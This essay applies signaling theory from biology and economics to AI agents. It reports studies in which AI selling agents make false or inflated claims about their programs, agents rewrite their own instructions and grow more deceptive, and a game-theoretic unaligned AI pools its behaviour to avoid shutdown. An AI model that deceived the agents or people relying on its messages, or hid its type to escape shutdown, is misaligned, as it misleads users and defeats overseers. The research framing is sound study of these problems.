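# Honest Signaling and Deception Among Competing AI Agents

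## What makes a message honest or deceptive?

Signaling theory is the study of communication between parties whose interests may differ. It developed in both biology and economics. Biologists asked why a frog's croak or a bird's alarm call deserves attention, and economists asked when an employer or a buyer should believe the other side. Both were trying to explain why communication goes on nearly everywhere, even though whoever knows more can often gain by misleading and a listener who expects lies should stop listening. The same question now applies to AI agents (AI systems that take actions towards a goal, today mostly built on language models), since some of them write messages that other agents act on.

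Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, built a market of this kind. The goods were real data-collection programs from an online store, ten for Amazon and ten for Instagram. An AI selling agent wrote each program's description, under a one-sentence instruction to get it selected more often, and an AI buying agent picked a program for each of 360 questions. The buying agent could read only the descriptions, which were at most 300 characters each. One of the Amazon programs read product pages and could answer 92% of the questions, while another, a database of sellers' contact details, could answer none.

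Each selling agent is a *sender*, the buying agent is the *receiver*, and a description is a *signal*, which is an act or trait that influences a receiver and exists because of that influence. The last part of the definition separates signals from *cues*. *Honest Signaling* (Hurd, 2010) gives the example of a mouse that rustles in the grass and reveals itself to an owl. Mice don't benefit from telling owls where they are, so the noise is a cue. The same sound can contain both a signal and a cue. A rattlesnake's rattle is a signal, but *A primer on animal communication* (2013) describes how warm snakes, which are more dangerous to squirrels, rattle louder and faster than cold ones. That difference is presumably a cue, since a cold snake gains nothing by letting a squirrel hear it.

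Noble (1999), in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, says a *conflict of interest* exists when successful communication would leave one party better off and the other worse off. The seller of the database has such a conflict with the buyer, but the seller of the good program does not, since that seller and the buyer both gain if the buyer learns the truth.

At first, the programs carried their vendors' descriptions, which differed enough for the buying agents to do well. The agents never chose the database and succeeded on 87–89% of the Amazon questions. Theorists call a pattern *separating* when different types of sender send different signals, as these vendors did, and *pooling* when all types send the same one. Either pattern can be an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. The vendors' descriptions were not an equilibrium,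 because the database's seller could win customers by describing a product it did not have.

Under Google's language model Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers did just that. They copied the most popular listings until, in one round, six programs' descriptions opened with the same sentence. The buying agents could no longer tell the programs apart and chose the first one listed for 61–79% of questions. Success on Amazon fell to about 30%, compared with 28% for a random pick. Under the other four language models, the sellers also added claims, some of them false, but the descriptions stayed distinct and buyers kept most or all of their success. All twenty markets had the same incentive to pool, but only four pooled. Equilibrium analysis can identify the incentives, but experiments are needed to show how far a given language model follows them in nineteen rewrites.

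Biologists apply a related idea to whole populations. An *evolutionarily stable strategy* is one that no rare alternative can invade once it is common. Plain description is probably not stable here, because a single seller who exaggerates could take some customers from the honest ones.

### Deception with and without intent

Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, call a signal reliable when it correlates with something the receiver benefits from knowing, closely enough that the receiver does better on average by using the signal than by ignoring it. This is what *honest* means in this field, and it doesn't require a strong correlation. For example, large male frogs tend to have deeper croaks, and a croak can be honest even though this correlation is often rather weak.

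A break in the correlation is deceptive only if the receiver comes away with a less accurate belief and the sender benefits. Hurd mentions field studies of birds in which about half of the alarm calls came when no predator was near, and the caller could eat what the flock abandoned. A sentry that mistook a falling leaf for a hawk and gained nothing would merely have made an error. In *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025) likewise distinguish deception from *hallucination*, in which a language model produces false or unsupported text without benefiting from it.

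This is *functional* deception. Philosophers have traditionally also required that the deceiver intend to cause a false belief. Fallis and Lewis (2017), in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, point out that this requirement excludes fireflies and butterflies, which have simply evolved to mislead. The functional definition needs only the signal, the true state, the receiver's response and who gained, all of which an observer can record for a bird or a piece of software without a theory of what either has in mind. "Gain" means fitness for the bird and, for software, something like a higher score on its objective or more frequent selection. Searcy and Nowicki add that mental states make little difference to their question, because a false alarm harms the flock equally whether or not the caller can form an intention.

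The definition leaves out what the sender knew. That matters for blame and for prediction, because an agent that can model its listener can invent a new lie for a new audience, which a firefly cannot do. Tang and colleagues infer part of what the sender knew without looking inside the language models. They showed each seller one real output record from its program. To measure honesty, they counted the claims that this record contradicted. To measure accuracy, they counted the claims that the program failed to deliver for most targets. Bad luck can make a claim inaccurate, but it hardly explains why a seller would contradict a record it was shown. The Gemini sellers' final Amazon descriptions averaged 4.7 claims that their own evidence contradicted, while no other language model's sellers averaged more than 0.8. Chen and colleagues also bring in a mental state, but less carefully. Their formal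 definition requires the receiver's belief to diverge from the *sender's* belief, so anyone applying it has to establish what the sender believes.

A harder problem appears once receivers adapt. The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* illustrates it with fireflies. A patch of forest holds a mate with probability 1/3, a predatory firefly with probability 1/6 and nothing of interest with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash the mating signal, so a flash raises the probability of a mate to 1. Then the predators evolve the same flash. Prey that sees a predator's flash assigns probability 0 to a predator, approaches and is eaten, which is deception on any functional reading. But suppose the prey population adapts and treats a flash as having a two-thirds chance of coming from a mate and a one-third chance of coming from a predator. A predator's flash now raises the prey's probability that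 a predator is present from 1/6 to 1/3. This makes the prey's belief more accurate, so by the letter of the definition the mimic has stopped deceiving.

Fallis and Lewis at first accepted that conclusion, but their later *Animal deception and the content of signals* proposed an account of what signals mean under which the mimic does mislead. A commenter on the essay argued that the problem was a different one, because the flash also doubles the probability of a mate, from 1/3 to 2/3, and the prey acts on its belief about a mate.

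Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, test for deception by asking whether the receiver would act differently if it could observe the truth, without referring to the receiver's beliefs. In their example, an AI is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with a human's preferences. The AI chooses whether to help, then the human chooses whether to shut it down. An unaligned AI gets −1 for helping or +1 for refusing, plus +10 if it stays on or −10 if it is shut down. Both types therefore help, so the human learns nothing about the AI's type and leaves it running. The human's belief is as accurate as before, but a human who could see the AI's type would shut down an unaligned one, so by this test the unaligned AI has an incentive to deceive.

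The test catches pooling, which a test of beliefs can miss. It also catches silence and other omissions, which Searcy and Nowicki would mostly not count as deceit. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez objects to functional theories more broadly because they label some perfectly cooperative signaling as deceptive. The most useful fix may be to define a signal's meaning by the cases where sender and receiver share an interest, an idea the firefly essay takes from Brian Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett. The flash then means "mate", no matter how many predators use it. Likewise, a selling agent that claims a feature its program lacks sends a deceptive signal, even to a buyer who has learned to ignore descriptions.

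### When free messages carry information

The buying agents faced *cheap talk*, meaning messages that cost nothing to send, carry no penalty and leave the receiver no way to check them. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses a two-state example to show when such messages can inform the receiver. A firm is hiring Sally, whose ability is high or low with equal probability. Only she knows which. The table gives Sally's payoff and then the firm's, in two versions of the example.

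| Sally's ability | Undemanding job | Demanding job, shared interests | Demanding job, conflicting interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Low | 1, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |

The two versions differ only in a low-ability Sally's payoff from the demanding job. When interests are shared, she would be miserable in that job, so she admits her low ability, the firm believes her, and both do as well as they can. When interests conflict, the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. If the firm believed her, a low-ability Sally would get 2 by claiming high ability and 1 by telling the truth. Both types would therefore claim high ability, so the firm would learn nothing from the claim. It would still consider the two types equally likely and expect a payoff of 0.5 from giving Sally the demanding job and 1.5 from giving her the undemanding one, so both types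 get the undemanding job.

A high-ability Sally now gets 0 instead of 2, the firm's average drops from 2 to 1.5, and a low-ability Sally gets the same 1 she would have got by being honest, so nobody gains from the possibility of lying. If the low type's payoff in the demanding job is below 1, honest talk can work again. Messages also carry no information when the sender gains whenever the receiver guesses wrong, because the sender has reason to destroy any correlation between the messages and the truth that the receiver could use.

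Most relationships fall in between. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a state that can take any value on a scale. In a standard version of their model, the sender wants the receiver to overestimate the state, but only by some amount *b*. Suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and she wants the firm to think it is 0.1 higher than it is. She cannot credibly report an exact number, because she would inflate it, and inflate it further if the firm discounted it.

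Sally can credibly make two vague claims about her ability. Suppose "modest" covers abilities below 0.3 and "strong" covers the rest, so that the firm's best estimates are 0.15 and 0.65. If Sally's ability is exactly 0.3, she would like an estimate of 0.4, which is midway between the two, so she doesn't care which word she uses. If her ability is below 0.3, the estimate from "modest" is closer to the one she wants, so she truthfully says "modest". The dividing point is 1/2 − 2*b*, where *b* is how far above her true ability she wants the estimate to be. When *b* reaches 1/4, the dividing point falls to zero, and from there on her words convey no information. When *b* is 0.01, up to seven distinct messages can be credible. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that the sender reveals only which interval the state lies in, and that the most informative equilibrium serves the receiver better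 as the two parties' preferences grow more alike.

Shared interests make informative talk possible but don't guarantee it. There is always a *babbling* equilibrium, in which the sender's words are unrelated to the state and the receiver ignores them. Farrell and Rabin find it absurd to expect babbling from people who share a language and a reason to use it, and they remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. The same might be true of the four language models whose sellers held back.

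Still, a seller that wants to be chosen whatever it sells is in the conflicting column, so theory gives a buyer no reason to trust its descriptions unless something besides its words changes. One possible change is that the buyer can check claims. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable information, in which senders can withhold information but not lie. Most real checks fall between the two and impose some *verification cost* on the receiver. Another possible change is a penalty for false claims. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, describe sellers who stake a deposit on a claim and forfeit it if the claim proves false. Backing a true claim then costs little compared with backing a false one, which can sustain a separating equilibrium.

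### Manipulation and reliability in animal signals

Biologists ran into the same difficulty. Early students of animal behaviour tended to treat signals as a cooperative exchange of information that benefited both parties or even the species. Searcy and Nowicki recount how Richard Dawkins and John Krebs attacked this view in 1978. They argued that natural selection favours behaviour that helps the actor, so an animal signals to make another animal do something useful to the signaler, and any information in the signal is likely to be false. The ethologist Hinde objected that they were attacking a straw man. Their attack succeeded anyway, but it implied that signaling should die out, because receivers should evolve to ignore signals that on average hold nothing of use, and then no animal has a reason to signal.

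Krebs and Dawkins gave the receiver a larger role in 1984. In Noble's summary, animals "mind-read". For example, a dog that sees bared teeth predicts an attack and flees. Once dogs react this way, a dog too weak to fight can manipulate them by baring its teeth. Selection then strengthens persuasion in senders and resistance in receivers, an *arms race* that should make signals ever costlier. Where interests coincide, signals should instead shrink to what Krebs and Dawkins called "conspiratorial whispers". Noble found no formal model behind these predictions and built some. In the simplest, signaling evolved only when both parties gained, and costly arms races never started. In a more complex model, where signals could vary in strength, they became less costly as interests converged, as predicted.

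Amotz Zahavi had offered a different answer in 1975, that signals are reliable because they are costly. Only a peacock in good condition, for example, can carry a large train. This is the *handicap principle*. The need for some such mechanism is clearest in threats. John Maynard Smith and his colleagues considered a population whose displays truthfully announced how far each animal would escalate. With nothing to back the threats, this honesty is not evolutionarily stable, because a mutant that always displayed the maximum would win contests without fighting and would spread, until receivers stopped paying attention.

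The field data fit neither view neatly. According to Hurd, a 1979 analysis by Peter Caryl found that few if any bird threat displays led to attack more than half the time, but later reviewers replied that displays do predict aggression, though weakly. Hurd compares such signals to $20 bills in a city where 5% of them are counterfeit. People still accept the bills but value each at $19. Similarly, liars and honest signalers can coexist as long as liars are rare enough that the signal is still worth heeding.

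### How competition reaches AI agents

Among animals, natural selection makes deceptive signals common when they benefit the sender. AI agents have no genes, but competition can have a similar effect on them in at least three ways.

Training is the most direct influence on whether a language model's messages are honest. Developers adjust the model's parameters to raise a reward, and if messages are rewarded for winning sales or approval, training reinforces the ones that win, whether or not they are true. Tang and colleagues cite work by Batu El and James Zou in which language models trained to win sales or votes became more deceptive. Every copy of the trained model then has the same tendency in later conversations.

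Users and firms also choose among systems, and their choices can make deceptive agents more common without changing any single agent. The evidence for this is thin. In the Gemini markets, programs that could answer almost nothing went from having no customers to being chosen between 867 and 1,926 times per market once their sellers inflated the claims about them. A firm that judged its selling agent by sales would have had reason to keep one that inflated its claims. But all ten sellers in each market ran on the same language model, so the experiment never had a dishonest model compete with a restrained one for the same customers.

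Agents can also revise their own strategies from experience after the developer has finished training them. The sellers that Lei and colleagues simulate do this by keeping a memory of past rounds. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let bidding agents compete for contracts, reflect on the record of the contest and rewrite their own instructions, with no change to the model's parameters. The agents became more deceptive. Ying and colleagues call the result an evolutionarily stable strategy, but that claim is stronger than their set-up supports, because they let the agents revise their instructions only once. One revision is enough to show the direction of change. To show stability, they would also need to test whether a few honest bidders could spread among the deceivers.

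## Does an honest signal have to be costly?

A selling agent can write a false description as easily as a true one, so a buyer learns little from the words alone. In the 1970s an economist and a biologist each proposed that a signal becomes believable when it is costly to send. Theorists have since shown that when the sender's and receiver's interests conflict, lying has to cost the liar more than it gains, but an honest signal may cost the sender nothing. They still disagree about how often honest animals do bear a cost, and about whether "costly signaling" is a sensible name for the theory.

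### Diplomas and peacocks

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence published a model of job applicants. Employers cannot observe ability, but they can see who has a degree, and studying is harder for less able people. If it is hard enough for them, only the able find a degree worth the effort. Employers can then pay graduates more because a degree indicates ability, even if the courses taught nothing useful. The encyclopedia article *Signaling game* gives a warranty as another example. A manufacturer whose products rarely break can offer one cheaply, while a maker of shoddy goods would keep paying for repairs.

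*Costly signalling theories* (Fraser, 2011) recounts how the biologist Zahavi developed his handicap principle. His 1975 version treated an ornament such as the peacock's train as a survival test, which a weaker male would have failed by starving or being killed by a predator. In this version, a male grew either the full ornament or none, and every male that grew it carried the same heavy burden. Real trains vary a good deal in size and brilliance, so in 1977 Zahavi proposed instead that each male adjusted his handicap to what he could bear. He later added that waste itself makes an advertisement convincing, and that the principle covers all signals.

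Theoreticians were sceptical. Maynard Smith objected in 1976 that a female who chose a handicapped male would have handicapped sons. According to Hurd, the idea gained wide support only after Alan Grafen published a formal model in 1990.

### When a signal separates two types

The logic is easiest to follow with two types of sender, good and bad. Both gain *b* if the receiver takes them for good, and a sender who stays silent gets nothing. Sending the signal costs a good sender *c_H* and a bad one *c_L*. A good sender is willing to signal if *b* − *c_H* is at least zero, and a bad sender stays silent if *b* − *c_L* is below zero. Both conditions hold when

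*c_H* ≤ *b* < *c_L*.

Receivers who believe the signal are then always right and have no reason to change either, so this is a separating equilibrium. The table shows the net gains in five cases, assuming that the receiver believes the signal.

| Case | Gain from being believed (good, bad) | Cost of sending (good, bad) | Net gain (good, bad) | Who sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly signal | 10, 10 | 2, 12 | 8, −2 | Good only |
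| A tool makes sending cheap | 10, 10 | 1, 1 | 9, 9 | Both |
| Free for good senders | 10, 10 | 0, 12 | 10, −2 | Good only |
| Unequal benefits | 10, 3 | 5, 5 | 5, −2 | Good only |
| Penalty for lying | 10, 10 | 0, 12 on average | 10, −2 | Good only |

Suppose a signal gains its sender 10 but costs good senders 2 and bad senders 12. Only good senders have reason to send it, so receivers can tell the two apart. If a new tool lets anyone send the signal for 1, bad senders start sending it too, and receivers can no longer learn anything from it. If half of all senders are good, receivers will come to treat each sender as equally likely to be good or bad, which might reduce the gain from sending to 5. Senders may still be unable to stop, since anyone who stays silent could look bad. Everyone then bears a cost of 1 without informing receivers. Job applications written with AI may be an example.

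The tool makes the signal less reliable by lowering the bad sender's cost. If good senders could signal at no cost (*c_H* = 0) while *c_L* stayed at 12, bad senders would still lose 2 by sending, so the signal would be as reliable as before. The good sender's cost doesn't keep senders honest, and it only has to be low enough that signaling is worthwhile for good senders.

When honest senders do bear a cost, it can cancel out what they gain from honesty. Suppose nine senders in ten are good. Without a signal, receivers would treat every sender as 90% likely to be good, which is worth 9 to each sender. With the costly signal, good senders get 8 and bad ones get 0, so all of them would prefer to have no signal. Scientific American describes a 1997 result by the biologist Carl Bergstrom and his colleagues in which stable honesty was so costly that receivers, too, would have been better off if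 the signal had never evolved.

Costs don't have to differ between the types if benefits do. H. Charles J. Godfray showed this in 1991 with nestlings that beg their parents for food. Begging can attract predators, which are presumably as dangerous to a full chick as to a hungry one, but a hungry chick gains more from a meal. In the table, the meal is worth 10 to a hungry chick ("good" here, since the parent wants to feed it) and 3 to a full one. Begging costs either chick 5, so only the hungry one begs. With a separate benefit for each type, the condition becomes *c_H* ≤ *b_H* and *c_L* > *b_L*. Begging could even cost the hungry chick more than the full one. Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues point out in *Honest signalling made simple* that this is realistic, since a hungry chick has little energy to spare. If begging cost the hungry chick 7 and the full one 4, their net gains would be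 3 and −1, and begging would still be honest.

When both types face the same cost, though, honesty can't be free, because any cost that deters the full chick also falls on the hungry one. The well-known prediction that honest begging must be costly comes from this assumption of equal costs, according to *One problem, too many solutions* (Számadó, Czégel and Zachar, 2019). *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, by Bergstrom and Lachmann, had already found free honest signals in the Sir Philip Sidney game, a standard model in which one relative asks another for help. Everyone did better with these signals than with the costly ones. Bergstrom and Lachmann also noted evidence that begging takes nestlings little energy, which had led some researchers to doubt that costly signaling applied to begging.

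The cost can also come after the signal, as a penalty for lying. If receivers catch 20% of liars and each one caught loses 60, a lie costs 12 on average, the same as the bad sender paid in the original example and more than the 10 it gains. If receivers catch only 15%, a lie costs 9 on average and is worth telling. Honest senders pay nothing unless receivers punish them by mistake. If that happens to 5% of them, honesty costs 3 on average, still less than the gain of 10. If it happens to more than one in six, the average cost exceeds the gain and honest senders stop signaling too. Forfeitable deposits for AI sellers work the same way.

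### What Grafen proved

In *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, Grafen (1990) replaced the two types with a continuous range of quality. Each male has a quality *q* that females can't see, and chooses a level of advertising *a*. Females use *a* to form an estimate *p* of his quality. His fitness, *w*(*a*, *p*, *q*), depends on all three. Grafen assumed that advertising lowers a male's fitness, that a higher estimate raises it, and that the fitness lost by advertising a little more, relative to the fitness gained from a slightly higher estimate, is greater for low-quality males.

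Under these assumptions, Grafen proved that an evolutionarily stable pair of strategies exists in which better males advertise more and females judge every male correctly. Conversely, he proved that in any stable system where males benefit from being judged more highly and better males advertise more, the signal must be honest, and extra advertising must be costly, and costlier for worse males.

The second proof can be put simply in words. Females would ignore advertising that didn't reveal quality, so at a stable point advertising must reveal it. A male always benefits when females estimate his quality to be higher, so only the added cost can stop him from advertising slightly more. A better male goes past the level where a worse one stops, so the same increase must cost him less.

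In Grafen's worked example, a male's quality, *q*, is his chance of surviving before the effect of advertising. Advertising at level *a* reduces that chance to *q* raised to the power *a*. His number of mates is proportional to *p* raised to the power *r*, and *r* is larger when females are choosier. With *r* set to 3 and the worst male's quality set to 0.2, Grafen's formulas give the following values for three males.

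| Quality | Advertising level | Survival after advertising | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 (the minimum) | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.09 | 0.011 |
| 0.8 | 6.9 | 0.21 | 0.109 |

If the middle male advertised at 6.9, females would mistake him for the best male, but his fitness would fall from 0.011 to 0.004. The best male survives about as well as the worst, and the middle male does worse than either. Field workers therefore can't test the theory by checking whether animals with bigger ornaments die sooner.

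In this example, males advertise more when females are choosier. They also advertise more when the worst male's quality is lower, because each male has to outdo the ones just below him. As the worst male's quality approaches zero, advertising rises without limit. Grafen also addressed Maynard Smith's objection with a version in which females want a mate who is still healthy after advertising, so his handicap harms them too. Males advertised less in this version, but their signals remained honest.

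Grafen limited his claims to persuasive signals, where the sender always wants the receiver to rate it more highly. His claims don't cover honeybees telling each other where food is. For persuasive signals, he wrote that if a trait signals quality, "then it must be a handicap", and that persuasion necessarily involves waste.

### Honest signals that cost nothing

*Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) uses a toy model to disprove the claim that honest signals must be wasteful. In the model, signaling any quality up to one's own is free and signaling a higher one is fatal, so everyone signals their true quality at no cost. The penalty doesn't have to be so abrupt. For Grafen's and Godfray's games, the paper constructs smooth cost curves that keep signals fully honest while making honest senders' costs arbitrarily small. In its example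 for Grafen's game, the cost stays below 0.01.

This is consistent with Grafen's theorem, which concerns the slope of the cost curve. At the level of advertising a male chooses, a small increase must cost him as much as it gains him, but the theorem doesn't fix the total cost of reaching that level. The large totals in Grafen's example come from the formula that raises quality to the power *a*, which Lachmann and colleagues call a strong and arbitrary constraint. If each male's cost curve stays nearly flat and then turns sharply upward at his true quality, the slope meets the theorem's condition and the total cost is close to zero.

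Few physical traits are likely to have such curves. A peacock's costs come from growing and carrying feathers, and they probably rise gradually with the size of the train, so honest peacocks incur a cost. Male sparrows, by contrast, show their fighting ability with a black throat patch, or bib, that costs almost nothing to grow. The bib is a *conventional signal*, one linked to its meaning only by convention and so open to cheating. Attacks by other birds deter cheats.

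Lachmann and colleagues explain the difference by what receivers can check. A peahen won't find out whether she got good genes for her chicks until long after mating, but a sparrow that doubts a rival's bib can test it by starting a fight. They therefore predict conventional signals where interests coincide or where receivers can verify the claim, and costly ones elsewhere. The evidence on sparrows is somewhat contentious, but paper wasps are a clearer case. A broken pattern of facial spots indicates a wasp's fighting ability, and Chisausky and colleagues cite studies in which weak wasps with such a pattern suffered much more aggression from other wasps.

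*Assessment signals*, which biologists often call indices, need neither punishment nor a burdensome display to stay honest, because a sender without the quality can't produce them. A spider that shakes its web as hard as it can, for example, reveals its weight to a rival. But signals that can't be faked may be rare. A red deer's deep roar indicates a large body, though a small stag could in principle grow a disproportionately long neck and roar just as deeply. Chisausky and colleagues think stags don't do this because the neck would harm them more than the roar would help. On that view, many apparent indices are ordinary signals that senders could fake only by greatly harming themselves.

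Punishment may also keep signals honest for longer than production costs do. If honesty depends on production costs, every sender gains by finding a less costly way to make the signal, and enough such discoveries can destroy it, as the tool did in the two-type example. Liars can't reduce a punishment that receivers control, and receivers have little reason to reduce it for them. But punishing is costly too, and some of the benefit goes to others who didn't help. Fraser compares this to the problem of getting people to punish free riders in a group. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* sets this problem aside by assuming that agents are willing to punish anyone who deceives them. In its model, harsh punishment keeps signals reliable without any memory of past behaviour, while milder punishment lets some deception persist.

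Language has to rely on costs of this kind. Lachmann and colleagues imagine a man asking a relative for food using six words: "goat", "rabbit", "apple", "one", "two" and "three". For production costs to keep him honest, "two" would have to be costly enough to stop him from asking for two goats when he needs one, but then it would be too costly to use for apples. The cost has to depend on the whole sentence, and listeners can arrange that by punishing harmful falsehoods, without having to punish every falsehood. A buyer whose car does 20 miles per gallon will be angry with a dealer who promised 30, but hardly with one who promised 10.

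### Costs or trade-offs?

In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) extended the result about free signals. They derived a general solution for games like Grafen's and Godfray's and found that an honest sender's cost can take any value, even a negative one, which means the signal benefits its sender whatever the receiver does. The two-type condition also allows negative costs. If *c_H* is −1 and *c_L* is 12, only good senders signal.

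*A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) concludes from this that biologists should give up both the handicap principle and the label "costly signaling". It argues that honesty depends on trade-offs, in which one quantity can't rise unless another falls. Grafen's middle male faces a trade-off between mates and survival. If he advertised like the best male, he would get about four times as many mates, but his chance of surviving would fall to less than a tenth of what it was. The best male faces a gentler trade-off, so his best level of advertising is higher, and the difference between the two levels reveals quality. On this reading neither male wastes anything, since each advertises at the level that benefits him most. A cost alone doesn't guarantee honesty, as the tool example shows, because everyone there bears a cost of 1 and the signal is still worthless.

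Számadó and colleagues' field evidence mostly counts against the handicap principle. They find no sign that costlier signals are more reliable, and they list studies of peacocks' trains, bowerbirds' bowers and deer antlers that failed to support the principle. This is a good case against it as a universal law, but a weaker one against handicaps in particular species because, as they acknowledge, researchers have never agreed on how to measure the relevant costs.

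Chisausky and colleagues offer the best defense of the older view. They adopt a distinction from Penn and Számadó's *The Handicap Principle* (2020) between the handicap *principle*, that honest signals must be costly, and the handicap *hypothesis*, that some signals are honest because they cost bad senders more, though good senders bear a cost too. They agree that the principle is false. But none of the free-signal results refutes the hypothesis, because those results show what is possible for some cost curves, not which curves animals have. Where costs rise smoothly, theory predicts that honest senders will signal somewhat more than would suit them if nobody were watching. Barn swallows fit this prediction, since their tail streamers are longer than is best for flight.

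*The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty* (Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry, 2014) extends the defense to indices. In its model, a physical link to quality keeps the signal honest, and selection can favour that link because dishonesty is costly. Fraser would also count punishment as a signal cost. Biologists already count the risk that a predator overhears a begging chick, and he sees no good reason to treat punishment by a receiver differently.

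Much of this dispute is about words. Számadó and colleagues write that signals are honest because deception is costly, and their opponents say nearly the same. The remaining disagreement is about what to measure. Someone who takes the handicap principle literally will measure how much signaling costs honest animals. Lachmann and colleagues instead recommend experimentally exaggerating an animal's signal and observing what happens to the animal, because only the cost of departing from the truth keeps signals honest.

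*Why not lie?* (Polnaszek and Stephens, 2014) reported an experiment that controlled the cost of signaling directly. The researchers placed pairs of blue jays in adjacent cages. Red lights that only the sender could see showed which of two states a trial was in, and the sender signaled by hopping to one of two perches. The receiver then chose a perch and earned food if its choice matched the state. In some sessions the sender also earned food for a match. In others it did best when the receiver responded the same way in both states. To raise the cost of signaling, the researchers required the sender to fly back and forth before it could signal.

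When the birds' interests agreed, senders were consistently honest and the extra flights made no difference. When interests conflicted and signaling took little extra flying, senders often lied. Deception fell sharply as the extra flying increased, and receivers followed signals more often when the signals were reliable. Polnaszek and Stephens presented this as the first experimental evidence that costs keep signals honest.

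Számadó and Penn, in *Why does costly signalling evolve?*, praised the experiment but disagreed that it supported the handicap principle. Honest and lying jays flew the same distance, so the experiment tested unequal benefits, as with Godfray's chicks, and not Grafen's claim that signals are costlier for low-quality senders. Honest senders bore a cost only because the experimenters imposed it on everyone. By the two-type condition, requiring extra flights only for false signals should have worked just as well. The receivers also couldn't see the flights, whereas Zahavi thought that receivers were convinced by a visible cost. Számadó and Penn also doubted that birds learning a game over many trials can show how signals evolve.

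These objections limit what the experiment shows about handicaps, but they don't undermine its main result, which is that raising the cost of a signal made senders more honest, and only when they had a reason to lie. In their reply, *Why are signals reliable?*, Polnaszek and Stephens (2015) claimed only that costs can be necessary for honesty in some circumstances. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* describes an experiment with human participants that came closer to separating the two accounts, because it varied the cost of the signal and the trade-offs independently. The trade-offs had much more influence on whether people signaled honestly.

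## How does the cost of checking determine how much lying survives?

Most accounts of honest signaling count only the sender's costs. *The corruption of honest signalling* (Dawkins and Guilford, 1991) points out that receivers also spend time and energy and take risks to get reliable information. A red deer stag guarding a group of females roars slowly at first, which is a poor guide to his strength. A challenger can find out how fast the defender can roar only by roaring at full rate himself, and both stags may end up exhausted. A female sage grouse who prefers males that attend the display ground regularly has to keep going there herself to check. Calling frogs attract predators, so a female who stays to listen shares the danger. Receivers would do best with a signal that is costly to send but not to assess. Antlers come close, but the feature that makes a display costly to give, such as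 its length, often makes it costly to assess too.

When a full assessment takes more effort than the extra information is worth, receivers settle for a conventional signal that is easier to assess, and senders save effort too. Some animals can rely on memory instead. Chickens fight when they first meet and afterwards remember who won. Stags can't do this, because they lose condition so quickly in the mating season that last week's contest is a poor guide to today's. Birds that meet too many strangers to remember each one can go by category. A bird that has lost to several rivals with the same plumage badge may learn to avoid every bird that has it. Predators do the same with warning colours. After a few foul-tasting yellow-and-black insects, they avoid every insect with those stripes, including harmless ones.

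Receivers keep such cheats rare by *probing*, or occasionally testing a signal in full. For example, a predator tries another striped insect, or a bird attacks a rival despite its badge. Probing is most rewarding when cheats are common. As they become rare, the prober usually eats something poisonous or faces a strong opponent, so receivers probe less and cheating becomes worthwhile again. Consistent with this account, Dawkins and Guilford cite Rohwer's finding that birds were more likely to respect badges when food was scattered than when it was clumped and worth fighting over.

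Dawkins and Guilford concluded that dishonest signals will be widespread, but their argument is verbal and can't be used to estimate how widespread. The claim also depends partly on how "honest" is defined. By Searcy and Nowicki's standard, a badge worn by a few cheats is still honest, because it is worth heeding on average. Dawkins and Guilford thought this standard would trivialize the word, since it could then describe a system full of mimics. Under either definition, a simple game can show how much cheating survives.

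### The checking game

Suppose a receiver can either believe a claim right away or check it first at a cost of *k*. A check exposes a false claim with probability *d* and never flags a true one as false. The receiver loses *L* by believing a false claim. A liar gains *g* if the receiver believes the lie and loses *F* if a check exposes it. A would-be liar can also stay silent and get nothing. In the separating condition, the chance of catching a liar was fixed, but here it depends on whether receivers find checking worthwhile.

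If nobody lied, no receiver would pay for checks, and lying would be safe. If receivers checked everything and the penalty were large enough, nobody would lie, and the checks would waste money. In the only stable outcome, some senders who could gain by lying do so, and receivers check some claims. This requires that lying and telling the truth be equally good for those senders, and that checking and not checking be equally good for receivers.

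Let *x* be the share of claims that are false. A check saves the receiver *xdL* on average and costs *k*, so the receiver is indifferent when

*x* = *k*/(*dL*).

Let *c* be the share of claims that receivers check. A check exposes a given lie with probability *cd*, so lying earns (1 − *cd*)*g* − *cdF* on average. This is zero when

*c* = *g*/(*d*(*g* + *F*)).

Suppose a check costs 1 and exposes half of all lies, a receiver loses 100 by believing a lie, and a liar gains 10 if believed and loses 40 if caught. Then 2% of claims are false and receivers check 40% of claims. If the penalty doubles to 80, receivers check only 22% of claims, and 2% are still false. At first, the heavier penalty makes lying unprofitable, so agents lie less. Checking then exposes too few lies to be worth its cost, so receivers check less until lying breaks even again.

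Receivers don't gain from the heavier penalty, because their total loss is 2 per claim under either one. With the lighter penalty, they lose 1.6 to lies that get through and spend 0.4 on checks. With the heavier one, they lose 1.78 to lies and spend 0.22 on checks.

Each side's behaviour thus depends on the other side's payoffs. Reducing lying requires changing *k*, *d* or *L*, which determine the receiver's payoffs. If a check cost 0.5 instead of 1, only 1% of claims would be false, and receivers would still check 40% of all claims.

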